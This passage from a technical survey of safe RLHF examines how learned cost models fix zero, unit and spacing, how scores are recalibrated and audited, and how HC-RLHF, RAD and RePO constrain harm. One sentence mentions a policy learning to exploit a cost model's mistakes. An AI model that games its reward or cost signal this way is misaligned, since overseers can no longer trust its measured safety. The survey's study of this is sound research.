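The cost model in the same paper didn't use them. Its loss contains only the sign of the safety label, so a minor and a severe harm both count as +1. Its scores still followed people's safety grades, and zero fell between grades 3 and 4, where the annotators put the boundary between unsafe and safe. This is good evidence that the zero is in the right place, but weaker evidence about the spacing between scores, because the grades themselves only give an order.

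A separate classifier did learn the severity levels, with 85% accuracy. It identified 94% of unsafe answers but assigned only 64% of the severe ones to the right level. Confusing severe harm with moderate harm could affect an expected cost more than many mistakes about minor harm.

The labels don't record how much worse a severe harm is than a minor one. Suppose one policy gives minor harms in 10% of its answers and another gives severe harms in 1%. If a severe harm is ten times as bad as a minor one, the two policies have equal expected harm. If it is a thousand times as bad, the second policy is a hundred times worse. Somebody has to choose this ratio, and it would be better to choose it openly than to let it depend on when training stops.

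### Ratios and known margins

People can also state such a ratio directly. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) uses ratios to learn penalties for a robot. In one simulated task, a point has to reach a goal without entering an orange region (true penalty −10) or a red region (true penalty −100). The learner receives 60 good, 60 bad and 60 very bad runs, and the only information about how they compare is the order of the groups.

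Given only the order of the runs, the method correctly identified both regions as forbidden but gave the red one too small a penalty. An expert then added that the gap between the bad and very bad runs was about four times the gap between the good and bad ones. The program tried different margins in the Bradley-Terry formula, inferred the penalties for each, and kept the margins that reproduced this ratio. This brought the inferred penalties much closer to the true ones.

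The ratio sets only the relative sizes of the gaps. The unit comes from the rest of the reward, which the method assumes is known, and the zero comes from a switch that turns a penalty off for harmless features. The expert's ratio was also ideal because Papadimitriou and Brown calculated it from the true rewards, so their results don't show whether people can judge that one gap is four times another, rather than two or ten times.

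A margin of known size can supply the unit as well, under a condition that Khorasani and colleagues worked out in September 2026. They consider several comparisons of answers to one prompt. Each comparison e has an unknown difference in reward Δ_e and a known margin c_e, and all of them share an unknown noise scale q. The model gives each comparison the score

t_e = (Δ_e − c_e) / q

One can think of σ(t_e) as the probability that people judge the first answer better by more than c_e. The question is whether the scores t_e determine q and the differences.

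Take three answers a, b and c with rewards of 5, 3 and 0, a noise scale of 2 and a margin of 1 in every comparison. The differences are 2 for a against b, 3 for b against c, and 5 for a against c, so the scores are 0.5, 1 and 2. The first two differences always add up to the third. If we add the first two scores and subtract the third, the rewards therefore cancel and only the margins remain:

0.5 + 1 − 2 = −(1 + 1 − 1) / q

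The left side is −0.5, so q must be 2. Multiplying each score by 2 and adding the margin recovers the differences 2, 3 and 5.

If the margin between a and c is 2 instead of 1, the scores become 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and both sides of the equation are zero, so q could be anything. Rewards of 8, 5 and 0 with a noise scale of 4 give the same scores. The margins can't determine q here because they equal the differences between fixed numbers for the three answers (2, 1 and 0), and changes in the unknown rewards can offset those numbers.

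By the theorem, the scores determine the scale and all the compared differences exactly when it is impossible to assign each answer a number so that the differences between these numbers equal the margins. Equivalently, there must be a cycle, a chain of comparisons that returns to its starting point, around which the margins don't cancel. A single comparison of two different answers is never enough, but comparing the same two answers with two different margins is. The scores never determine the zero.

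Existing data almost never meet the condition. Khorasani and colleagues excluded comparisons of an answer with itself and found no suitable prompt among 6,765 in HelpSteer2 and only 12 among 22,756 in HelpSteer3. Most prompts have just one pair of answers. Labels such as "much better" also don't give the scores t_e or a margin in known units. To use the theorem for costs, a team would have to ask new questions, such as whether one drive is worse than another by more than 10 hazard steps, and repeat them often enough to estimate the probabilities.

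In their training method, they therefore learn a relative noise scale from features of the prompt and don't claim that it equals the true noise. The learned scale still seems to help. Their best 8-billion-parameter language model won 65.3% of comparisons with one trained by ordinary direct preference optimisation, while a version with the same scale for every prompt won 56.6%. A reward model judged the answers, so these win rates measure the quality of the answers, not the accuracy of the scale.

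### Feedback types compared

The table assumes enough data and honest, attentive annotators.

| Feedback | Zero | Unit | Spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise | No | Only relative to the noise | Yes, but large gaps need very many judgments |
| Comparisons without errors | No | No | Order only, unless step costs add up |
| One safety threshold | Yes | No | Little, and mostly near the threshold |
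| Two thresholds with known costs | Yes | Yes | Yes if the noise is normal, but poor far from the thresholds |
| Numerical ratings | Yes, if annotators share a standard | Rating points | As fine as the categories, with a ceiling at the top |
| "Slightly", "much" worse | No | Relative to the noise, or set by a penalty | Better for large gaps, up to the highest grade |
| Severity levels | Yes, if one level is "safe" | No | Order of the levels, until somebody assigns them costs |
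| Ratios between gaps | No | No | Yes, for the groups compared |
| Known margins around a suitable cycle | No | Yes | Yes, for the outcomes compared |

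## Can scores be corrected after training and compared across prompts?

Ratings, anchors and graded comparisons are all used to train a cost model. A team can also correct a model's scores after training, without changing the model. To do this, it has to audit some outcomes by measuring their true costs or getting people to agree on them. It can then use these outcomes to adjust the whole scale or to correct only the average.

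### Fitting an increasing curve

Isotonic regression redraws the scale. It sorts the audited outcomes by score and finds the values f that lie closest to the measured costs without ever falling as the score rises:

minimise Σ (C_i − f_i)² subject to f_1 ≤ f_2 ≤ … ≤ f_n

C_i is the measured cost of the outcome with the i-th lowest score. Suppose four audited drives, sorted by score, cost 2, 8, 5 and 18. The 8 and 5 are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average and returns 2, 6.5, 6.5 and 18. It then uses linear interpolation to convert scores that fall between those of the audited drives.

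The method uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't matter how much training compressed them. If somebody audited all ten runs from the earlier example, the curve would pass through every true cost, and the mean would be 22. Menon, Jiang and colleagues (2012) prove a similar result for probabilities in *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss*. With enough data, isotonic regression recovers the true probabilities exactly from the best possible ranking.

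One of their examples was online advertising, where such corrections are now common. A website needs only the order of the click probabilities to choose the most promising ad, but prices depend on the probabilities themselves. *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (2022) points out that models trained to rank estimate these probabilities badly, because changing the scores without changing their order doesn't affect the loss. *LiRank* (2024) describes LinkedIn's ranking system, which has an isotonic layer inside the neural network for this reason.

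The correction can be very accurate when there is plenty of data. *Merge Hulls Without Copying Vertices* (2026) tests it on a week of display advertising with 45.8 million impressions. Because the model's training data kept only a tenth of the ads that nobody clicked, its click probabilities were far too high. A curve fitted to the sixth day's clicks cut the calibration error on the seventh day from 0.41 to 0.0015. But data on harm rarely has the advantages of advertising data. Advertisers observe millions of outcomes a day, and each is either a click or no click, so a few extreme outcomes can't dominate the average.

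### An audit of three runs

Suppose a team can audit only three of the ten runs and picks them at random. Of the 120 possible choices, 56 contain neither unsafe run, so the audit misses both 47% of the time.

Suppose it picks the runs that cost 2, 8 and 18. Isotonic regression has no measurements above 18, so it extends the curve flat and gives the two worst runs a cost of 18 each. The estimated mean is 9.8, less than half the true mean of 22, and the policy appears to be well within its limit of 20. Menon and colleagues describe the same weakness causing overestimates. If the highest-scoring ad in the sample happened to get a click, the method predicts a 100% chance of a click for every ad that scores higher.

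### Correcting only the average

The second method doesn't require an accurate curve. It adds the average error on the audited outcomes to the average of the converted scores:

estimated mean cost = average of f(S) over all outcomes + average of C − f(S) over the audited outcomes

S is an outcome's score and f(S) is the cost the curve assigns to it. The estimate is right on average if the audited outcomes are a random sample and the curve was fitted to other outcomes. Isotonic regression preserves the mean of the data it fits, so the errors on those data always average zero and would not correct the estimate. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) avoids this by computing each error with a curve fitted without that outcome.

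Suppose the team keeps the curve from its first audit, which gave a mean of 9.8, and audits three more runs chosen at random from the ten.

| Unsafe runs in the second audit | Chance | Corrected mean |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47% | 9.1 or 9.8 |
| Only the run that cost 60 | 23% | 23.1 or 23.8 |
| Only the run that cost 100 | 23% | 36.5 or 37.1 |
| Both | 7% | 50.5 or 51.1 |

Weighted by their chances, these results average exactly 22. However, nearly half of the audits would still make the policy look safe.

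A good ranking can improve the audit by helping the team choose which runs to check. Landesberg and Narayan note that the sample need not be uniform if each error is weighted by the inverse of its outcome's chance of selection. If the team always audits the two highest-scoring runs and picks the third at random from the other eight, an error in the third counts eight times. The corrected mean is then 22.2 in seven cases out of eight and 20.6 in the eighth, so every audit detects the violation. This works because the ranking in the example is perfect, and the audit would usually miss a severe run that had a low score.

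During training, the update of the multiplier λ could use the corrected mean instead of the learned mean, so that λ would rise whenever the policy actually exceeded its limit. But the correction adds the same amount to every run's score, so the policy would still have too little incentive to avoid the worst runs. Correcting the scores with an isotonic curve fixes this too, if the audit includes enough severe runs.

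### Tests on language-model judges

Researchers have tested both methods on judges, language models that grade other models' answers. Landesberg and Narayan collected answers to 4,961 prompts from five policies. A cheap judge and GPT-5 both scored every answer, and GPT-5's scores, from 0 to 1, were treated as the truth. Fitting the cheap judge's scores to a sample of GPT-5's cut the typical error in a policy's average score by 72%, from 0.083 to 0.023. Before the correction, none of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true average. When they also corrected the mean, about 95% of the intervals contained it.

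They fitted the curve to answers from one policy and checked whether it held for the others. It held for a larger model and for the same model with different instructions, but it overestimated quality by 0.31 for a policy told to write poor, confusing answers. A policy that has learned to exploit a cost model's mistakes would probably resemble this last policy more than the others.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend auditing 50 to 200 answers from each new policy. They also warn that an average error of zero can hide errors in subgroups or among extreme outcomes. Their sample sizes may be too small to detect rare harms. If 1% of answers are severely harmful, a random audit of 50 answers misses all of them 61% of the time, and an audit of 200 misses them all 13% of the time.

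Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly a correction borrowed from another model can fail. The judges in this study gave yes-or-no verdicts, for which there is an old formula from epidemiology. Applied to harm, it is:

true unsafe share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A judge's sensitivity is the share of unsafe answers it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe answers it passes. If a judge with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 30% of answers, the true share of unsafe answers is (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1), or about 29%.

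Fiedler compared two small language models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judges' raw verdicts put it about 12 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 22 or 33 points, depending on the judge. A mean correction that used audited answers from each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated its lead at 13 to 15 points.

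One advantage of the formula over a fitted curve is that it can stay nearly unbiased when the audited sample is unrepresentative. In a test on preferences between answers, Landesberg and Narayan varied one side's share of wins in the audited sample, while the true share stayed near 51%. When the share in the sample was 30% or 70%, the curve's estimates were off by 0.14, but the formula's were nearly unbiased. When the sample was representative, the curve was much more precise.

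A corrected average can also be right when the scores contain little information. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, tested 33 judge configurations on 4,501 answers to workplace tasks, each rated from 1 to 9 by a worker with experience of the job. Every configuration ranked answers better than chance, but the share of answers judged acceptable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9% across configurations, compared with 61.1% for the workers.

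Isotonic regression reduced the error in the mean rating to at most 0.003 points for the 32 configurations with nearly complete scores, but the corrected scores explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings. A constant fitted to the same labels estimated the overall share of acceptable answers about as well, without using a judge. Adding scores this weak to an audit can reduce the standard error by at most 1 − √(1 − 0.085), or about 4%, so the audit alone would be almost as precise.

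Lyu and Thompson also found that the correction has to be fitted to the quantity being estimated. Curves fitted to the mean rating still left a median error of 10.7 percentage points in the acceptable share. A curve that gets the mean cost right could likewise give the wrong share of unsafe outcomes.

One curve for all prompts may not be enough either. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) studied reward models that estimate whether a partial solution to a mathematics problem will end in a correct answer. Isotonic regression and two other simple corrections typically failed on competition problems harder than the ones used to fit them. Retraining the reward model's last layer, which can take the problem into account, worked better. For one language model's solutions, it cut the calibration error on the competition problems from 0.51 to 0.07.

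*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* gives the same reason for caution about reward models in general: a score can mean one thing for a coding question and another for a creative writing prompt. It adds that scores drift as reinforcement learning changes the policy, so a curve fitted to an earlier policy goes out of date.

### Selecting answers from many prompts

Comparisons within a prompt can't detect that prompt's offset. If the offset places a harmful answer about medicines below a harmless one about gardening, an increasing curve can't correct the error, because it never changes the order of two scores. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measures how much such errors matter when a team selects training data.

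Their test pools answers to many prompts, keeps the 30% with the highest reward scores, and calculates their average human rating. They report accuracy within prompts separately. The main pool came from HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2. It contained 378 prompts with four answers each, rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. Six existing reward models selected answers with average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible selection.

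In a separate experiment, they trained reward models to predict ratings with a loss that splits into two parts:

loss for one prompt = error in the differences between answers + (mean score − mean rating)²

Suppose people rate four answers 0, 1, 3 and 4, and the model scores them 1, 2, 4 and 5. The differences between answers are all correct, so the first part is zero. The mean score is 3 and the mean rating is 2, so the second part is 1. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one version with both parts, one without the second part, and one with the mean ratings shuffled among prompts, keeping everything else the same. They repeated the training with five random seeds and tested the models on 1,123 new prompts.

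At 1.7 billion parameters, the model with correct means selected answers rated 0.118 points higher than the model without mean targets did, and 0.111 points higher than the model with shuffled means. But the model without mean targets was slightly more accurate at ranking answers to the same prompt (0.761 against 0.753), so someone choosing between the two by the usual accuracy test would have picked the one that selected lower-rated answers. The pattern was the same at 0.6 billion parameters.

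A team without mean ratings might try to remove the prompt offsets instead, for example by scoring several reference answers generated for each prompt and subtracting their mean score from the score of every other answer to that prompt. This preserves the ranking of answers within each prompt and cancels any offset. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried this with twelve reference answers per prompt, written by two small language models, the selections got worse for all six reward models.

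| Reward model | Trained on | Share of selection replaced | Rating of answers removed | Rating of answers added | Change in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | Comparisons | 50% | 3.31 | 2.65 | −0.333 |
| Skywork (Llama) | Comparisons | 50% | 3.24 | 2.71 | −0.264 |
| Tulu 3 | Comparisons | 38% | 3.15 | 2.76 | −0.148 |
| ArmoRM | Ratings | 28% | 3.30 | 2.84 | −0.128 |
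| URM | Ratings | 31% | 3.27 | 2.79 | −0.150 |
| DPA | Ratings | 23% | 3.21 | 2.92 | −0.066 |

Subtracting a reference mean lowers quality because some prompts have better answers than others. About a quarter of the variation in the human ratings was between prompts, and the subtraction removes much of the corresponding variation in the scores. Surprisingly, the models trained on comparisons also lost quality. Their training loss doesn't determine the level of a prompt's scores, but the networks evidently learned something useful about it. The subtraction also lowered quality in nearly every case on two other datasets, for summaries and for following instructions.

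The raw score levels are unreliable across prompts, though. In HelpSteer2, the human ratings hardly varied between prompts, but differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores. For five of the six models, a score threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one half of the HelpSteer pool kept 46% to 60% of those in HelpSteer2. A safety limit set at a fixed score could similarly let through a different share of answers when users start asking different questions.

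Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tried to combine the advantages of both by fitting separate weights to the reference mean and to an answer's distance from it. On new prompts, this changed the average rating by between −0.011 and +0.018 points. The best of several other calibrators raised it by 0.024 points, within the margin of error. Better selections may not improve the trained model either. In a preliminary test, judges had no preference between a model fine-tuned on data selected by raw scores and one whose data was selected after the subtraction.

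### The same problem in an average cost

These experiments measured helpfulness, but an average cost also combines scores from different prompts. Suppose a cost model gives a score of 1 both to gardening answers with a true cost of 10 and to medicine answers with a true cost of 50. If the audited answers with this score are split evenly between the two topics, an isotonic curve assigns them all a cost of 30, and the average is right.

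Now suppose the policy learns to avoid such answers about gardening but keeps giving them about medicines. An answer that scores 1 then has a true cost of 50, but the curve still gives 30. Users are still asking the same questions. Landesberg and Narayan stress that a correction can fail because the answers have changed, even if the prompts have not.

One could fit a separate curve for each kind of prompt. The advertising test did this for 280 traffic segments, but it had millions of outcomes to divide among them. Training on each prompt's mean cost, as in *Poolwise*, would address the offsets directly, though it needs absolute ratings of harm.

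Subtracting a reference mean is less of a problem for averaging scores than for selection, which needs the right level for every prompt. The adjusted scores average to the difference between the policy's mean cost and the reference model's. If the spacing and unit are right, adding back the reference model's true mean cost restores the correct level, and an audit could estimate that single number.

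### Win rate as a common scale

Another option is to replace each score with the answer's win rate against a reference model. *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for image generators, partly because different reward models use very different score ranges. For each prompt, they generate several images with the original model and score each image by its average Bradley-Terry probability of beating the others. When they trained the image generator SDXL with these win rates, its images beat the original model's 61.1% of the time, compared with 58.5% for direct preference optimisation, as judged by the same reward model used in training.

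For costs, the equivalent is the probability that an answer is worse than a reference answer to the same prompt. If three reference answers score 0, 1 and 2, an answer that scores 4 has an average probability of 0.94 of being worse. Prompt offsets cancel, and the probability is on the same scale from 0 to 1 for every prompt.

The scale has a clear meaning, but it measures severe harm poorly. An answer that scores 8 has a probability of 0.999, hardly higher than that of the answer that scores 4. If 1% of answers are catastrophic, they can add at most 0.01 to the average, however bad they are. The value also depends on the reference model. An average of 0.5 means roughly that the policy is worse than the reference as often as it is better, and such a policy may still be dangerous if most of the reference answers to a prompt are dangerous. Before using win rates to enforce a cost limit, a team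 would still have to find out what true costs they correspond to.

### Auditing the current policy

To correct the absolute level of a learned cost, a team must measure or agree on the true cost of some outcomes from the current policy. Old audits can mislead because training changes both which outcomes occur and what their scores mean. The online adjustment of the dead zone also used fresh outcomes, but only their safety labels.

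This condition is easy to meet in a simulator. For a car on real roads, the team can count hard swerves, but it can't wait for enough collisions to measure the tail of the cost distribution. For a language model, reviewers can read a few hundred answers after each round of training, but somebody first has to decide how many rude answers are as bad as one recipe for a poison. If nobody can decide, the reviewers can still measure how often each kind of harm occurs, but they can't turn those frequencies into an expected cost.

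## Can the limit be restated so that it needs less?

A team that can't agree on the costs of different harms could instead limit how often harm occurs, or require a policy to do no worse than an existing one. Some of these limits stay correct even when the cost model compresses high costs.

### Four limits on ten runs

The ten earlier runs have costs of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 18, 60 and 100. The learned scores rank and label them correctly but put the two unsafe runs only slightly above zero. Suppose the reference policy is a careful robot whose runs all have a cost of 15 and a score of −1 from the same cost model. The table applies four limits to the ten runs.

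| Limit | True costs | Learned scores | What the scores have to get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No costlier than the reference at any rank | Broken (100 against 15) | Broken (2 against −1) | Order |
| At most 10% of runs above a cost of 20 | Broken (20%) | Broken (20%) | Order and the place of the threshold |
| Mean no higher than the reference's | Broken (22 against 15) | Met (−1.7 against −1) | Spacing |
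| Mean at most 20 | Broken (22) | Met (−1.7 against 0) | Spacing and zero |

The ten runs break all four limits, but the learned scores reveal only the first two violations.

The first limit is called first-order stochastic dominance. To check it, one sorts each policy's costs from lowest to highest and compares the two lists rank by rank. (Strictly, the distribution with the larger values dominates, so the reference's costs dominate a safe policy's.) An increasing transformation of all the costs doesn't change the result, so compression doesn't affect it. If a policy's cost is no higher than the reference's at any rank, a correct order is therefore enough to show that its mean true cost is no higher either.

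However, many pairs of policies can't be compared in this way. The careful robot isn't cheaper than the ten runs at every rank either, since seven of them cost less than 15. A policy can also pass while being unsafe. Suppose a more reckless reference policy has runs that cost 1, 3, 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 25, 70 and 120. The ten runs are cheaper at every rank, so they pass, but their mean is still 22. If the reference's worst run cost 99 instead of 120, the ten runs would fail by one point, even though their mean would still be lower than the reference's (22 against 24.8).

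The second limit caps the probability of an unsafe run. Two true costs are above 20 and two scores are above zero. Any increasing transformation that keeps the limit at zero gives the same count, so the order among the safe runs or among the unsafe runs doesn't matter. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a limit on expected cost can't guarantee such a probability. They constrain a quantile instead, which is equivalent to capping the probability because at most 10% of runs cost more than 20 exactly when the 90th percentile of cost is at most 20.

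A team could use a recorded drive as the threshold instead of a number, and require that at most 10% of drives be worse than that one. *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (Gilbert, Weng and Xu, 2016) shows how to find the policy with the best quantile from a ranking of complete runs. The algorithm takes a run from the middle of the ranking and computes which policy is most likely to do better than that run. It then moves up or down the ranking, depending on whether that probability is high enough. This takes about ten steps if the ranking has 1,000 distinct levels. However, the algorithm also requires the probability that each action leads to each state.

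The third limit, on the mean relative to the reference, is unaffected by a constant added to every score. It does depend on the spacing, because the learned scores make the ten runs look cheaper than the careful robot's. The fourth also needs a zero. Suppose the scores have the true spacing but are all 1 point too low. The ten runs then average −0.6 and the careful robot's −2, so the relative limit correctly shows a violation while the fixed limit appears to be met. (A relative limit with a margin, such as "at least 5 points cheaper than the reference", also needs the unit.)

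### Limits over many prompts

For a language model, the ranked list in the first limit mixes answers to different prompts, so the order has to be right across prompts as well as within them. Suppose half of the prompts are about gardening and half are about medicines, and each policy has one fixed answer for all gardening prompts and another for all medicine prompts.

| | Policy, true cost | Reference, true cost | Policy, score | Reference, score |
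|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 3 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Medicines | 40 | 20 | 8 | 4 |

The cost model ranks the two answers to each prompt correctly. When sorted, the policy's scores are 3 and 8 and the reference's are 4 and 9, so the policy seems to have the lower cost at both ranks. But its true mean cost is 21.5, against 14.5 for the reference. Checking dominance separately for each prompt would avoid the error, because the policy is clearly worse on medicines. However, this limit is much stricter, since one prompt with slightly worse answers violates it.

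A cap on the probability of unsafe answers requires the correct threshold for every prompt, which safety labels are meant to provide. A limit on the mean score relative to another policy's still works if the offset differs between prompts, because both policies answer the same prompts and the offsets cancel. However, one point of score must represent the same amount of harm on every prompt. A fixed limit on the mean has the same requirement, and the average of the offsets must also be correct.

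### The missing origin

*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a relative limit partly for this reason. It requires the trained model to beat a reference model's average safety score by a chosen margin. Subtracting the reference's average score from a fixed threshold gives such a margin, so the two forms are equivalent for a given safety model. But adding an offset to each prompt's scores changes what a fixed threshold requires without changing what the margin requires.

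Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, study a policy that must maximise one group's average reward while keeping another group's above a fixed floor, which works like a ceiling on cost. Both rewards are estimated from comparisons. Comparisons don't reveal prompt offsets, so whoever sets the floor has to state it on the same scale as the true reward. A floor set relative to the reference policy avoids this problem, but they stress that it is a different constraint.

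They then bound the error for a fixed floor. They assume that people follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and answer, with values between −B and B. The error in any learned reward is then, with high probability, at most a constant times

(1/γ) · √((k + ln(1/δ)) / (N·s))

Here N is the number of comparisons, k the number of features, δ the allowed probability of failure, and s a measure of how well the comparisons cover the features. The term γ is the smallest curvature of the logistic loss over all possible gaps between two rewards, which can be as large as 2B:

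γ = 1 / (2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B))

Low curvature means the data provide little information about a gap's size, which is the difficulty with large gaps described earlier. The next table shows how fast the bound worsens as the range of values grows.

| B | Largest gap | γ | Comparisons needed for the same bound, relative to B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.105 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.018 | 35 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.0025 | 1,800 |
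| 5 | 10 | 0.000045 | 5.3 million |

Even if we accept an error in proportion to the range, and so five times as large at B = 5 as at B = 1, we still need about 210,000 times as many comparisons. The bound is a worst case, and real errors can be much smaller. But severe harms widen the range of a cost model.

The guarantee applies to the trained policy's true reward, which falls short of the floor by at most the estimation error plus a term that shrinks as training continues. A cautious version of the algorithm raises the floor by the estimation error, so the policy it returns meets the original floor with high probability. If the error is too large for any policy to meet the raised floor, the algorithm stops without returning one.

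This guarantee depends on assumptions that already set the zero point. Latham and Moharrami assume that the comparisons determine every feature's weight, which rules out any combination of features that would add the same amount to all answers to a prompt. The zero point therefore comes from the form of the model rather than from people's judgments. If the true rewards contain an offset that the features can't express, the guarantee no longer applies.

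Latham and Moharrami's experiment shows a large gap between theory and practice. They used a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons to choose between two candidate answers to each prompt, maximising a learned safety score with a floor on learned helpfulness. The policy met the floor almost exactly on the training prompts and fully on the test prompts. But the fitted weights allowed a B of about 116, which makes γ around 10^(−101) and the bound useless. They also set the floor at 70% of the way from the reference policy's average score to the best achievable one. An offset would shift the floor and the scores together, so the limit was in effect relative. They say that the floor isn't externally calibrated and that the scores don't measure true welfare.

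### Testing the learned average

HC-RLHF, the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, keeps the fixed limit on the average and adds a test at the end. The finished language model answers prompts that the team held back from training (4,000 in the main experiments), and the cost model scores the answers. The test then computes an upper confidence bound:

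U = mean score + t · s / √m

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores, m is the number of answers, and t comes from Student's t distribution. If U is above the limit, the algorithm returns no model. By the theorem, the probability of returning a model whose expected cost exceeds the limit is at most δ, which was 10% in the experiments. This guarantee assumes that the sample mean is roughly normally distributed and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts.

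But this expected cost is an average of learned scores. The ten runs have a mean score of −1.7 and a standard deviation of 2.0, so with t = 1.38 the upper bound is −0.83. They pass the test with 90% confidence, although their true mean breaks the limit. Testing more runs would only narrow the interval around the wrong mean. Zero may also be the wrong threshold, because the researchers trained the cost model on comparisons alone, without the safety labels that Safe RLHF uses, yet still treated a score of zero as the boundary of harm.

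In 30 trials with a small language model, every returned model met the limit on held-out prompts. In another experiment, with one trial for each of five limits from 0 down to −12, HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. Both experiments used the cost model to check whether the limit was met. GPT-4o-mini rated HC-RLHF's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's for 46 of 100 prompts and more harmful for 29, which is some outside evidence that the answers improved. These ratings are also comparisons, so they don't establish how harmful either model was.

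The same kind of test could give a guarantee about true harm if people judged the answers. For example, if reviewers find no unsafe answer in a random sample of 300, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the model's answers are unsafe by their standard.

### Training towards dominance

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replace the limit on the average with a dominance constraint, in a method called RAD. The goal is for the policy's costs to be lower than the reference policy's across the whole distribution. Dominance either holds or fails, which gives training little to work with, so they use a smoother condition:

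∫₀¹ max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q(q)) dq ≥ κ

Q(q) is the policy's cost at quantile q, so Q(0.9) is its 90th-percentile cost, and Q_ref is the same function for the reference policy. The formula adds up the differences between Q_ref and Q at the quantiles where Q is lower and requires the total to be at least κ.

The condition ignores the quantiles where the policy has the higher cost. The seven lowest-cost runs of the ten fall below the careful robot's constant cost of 15 by 15, 13, 11, 9, 7, 5 and 3 points. These gaps total 63, or 6.3 per run over all ten, which meets a requirement of κ = 6 despite the runs that cost 60 and 100. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the condition doesn't certify dominance. Their guarantee of a lower average holds only if the gaps where the policy has the higher cost vanish, which they say typically happens late in training.

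The condition also uses the sizes of the gaps, so RAD requires the spacing and the unit, which dominance itself does not. The versions that give more weight to high costs require them too. One of these uses only the worst tenth of the distribution, where compression is likely to be greatest.

They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters, using a cost model that had again learned from comparisons alone. The cost model scored 55% of the reference policy's answers below zero, 93% of Safe RLHF's, and between 88% and 97% of RAD's, depending on the weighting. They describe the answers below zero as safe. But the reference policy's average score was also about zero, so these percentages may mostly measure how often a model's answer scored better than a typical reference answer.

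GPT-4o-mini also compared how the models answered prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The table shows results for three of the seven versions of RAD, averaged over three training runs.

| Version of RAD | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | Tie | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All quantiles weighted equally | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| Worst tenth only | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
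| Weight rising exponentially towards high costs | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |

Giving more weight to high costs seems to have helped a little, though results varied considerably between training runs. The version with equal weights did no better than the ordinary limit on the average cost.

The guarantee covers learned costs, but dominance could also limit true harm. If the scores ordered all answers correctly across prompts, and the policy really were no costlier than the reference policy at any quantile, then its true average harm could not be higher either, however compressed the scores were. Real cost models are far from ordering answers this well. The one in Safe RLHF ordered about three quarters of pairs correctly, and each pair consisted of two answers to the same prompt.

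### Stopping safe answers from offsetting unsafe ones

RePO, the method in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, aims to prevent the safety compensation described earlier. It replaces Ĉ with max(0, Ĉ), which counts only costs above zero, so a very safe answer cannot offset an unsafe one. The weight λ on this penalty can rise but never fall.

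For the ten runs, the average of max(0, Ĉ) is (1 + 2)/10 = 0.3. This is above zero, so it detects the violation that the plain average misses. With the true spacing, the average would be 2.4. The scores therefore understate the excess by a factor of eight, but the wrong spacing can't reduce it to zero.

The underlying requirement is that no answer scores above zero, which is a probability cap of 0% and needs only a correct threshold. But until the policy meets it, the penalty depends on how far above zero the unsafe answers score, so a compressed scale still adds little extra pressure to avoid the worst ones first. The requirement is also much stricter than a limit on the average. If a robot has nine runs that cost 15 and one that costs 25, its mean cost is 16, which is within the limit of 20, but RePO would keep penalising it.

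A theorem shows that the penalised problem is equivalent to requiring the learned cost Ĉ to satisfy Ĉ ≤ 0 for every answer, though in practice the researchers capped λ. They used the published Safe RLHF cost model, which learned from safety labels, so its zero has a better basis than the zero in HC-RLHF or RAD. The table gives the share of answers judged safe.

| Starting model | Judge | Before training | Safe RLHF | RePO |
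|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Cost model | 44.0% | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| Alpaca-7B | GPT-4 | 23.7% | 51.2% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Cost model | 41.6% | 76.7% | 91.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-4 | 22.0% | 45.9% | 68.6% |

The cost model and GPT-4, which had no part in the training, both rated RePO safer than Safe RLHF, and GPT-4 found the larger difference. They scored answers to mostly different prompts, so the gap between their percentages doesn't measure the cost model's error. GPT-4 still rated more than a quarter of RePO's answers unsafe, so RePO is far from guaranteeing that every answer is safe. The Safe RLHF version of Alpaca had an average learned cost of −12.5, far below its limit of zero, yet the cost model scored 9% of its answers as unsafe. RePO improved safety without reducing helpfulness in this case, since its average reward rose by 1.01, while Safe RLHF's fell by 0.71.

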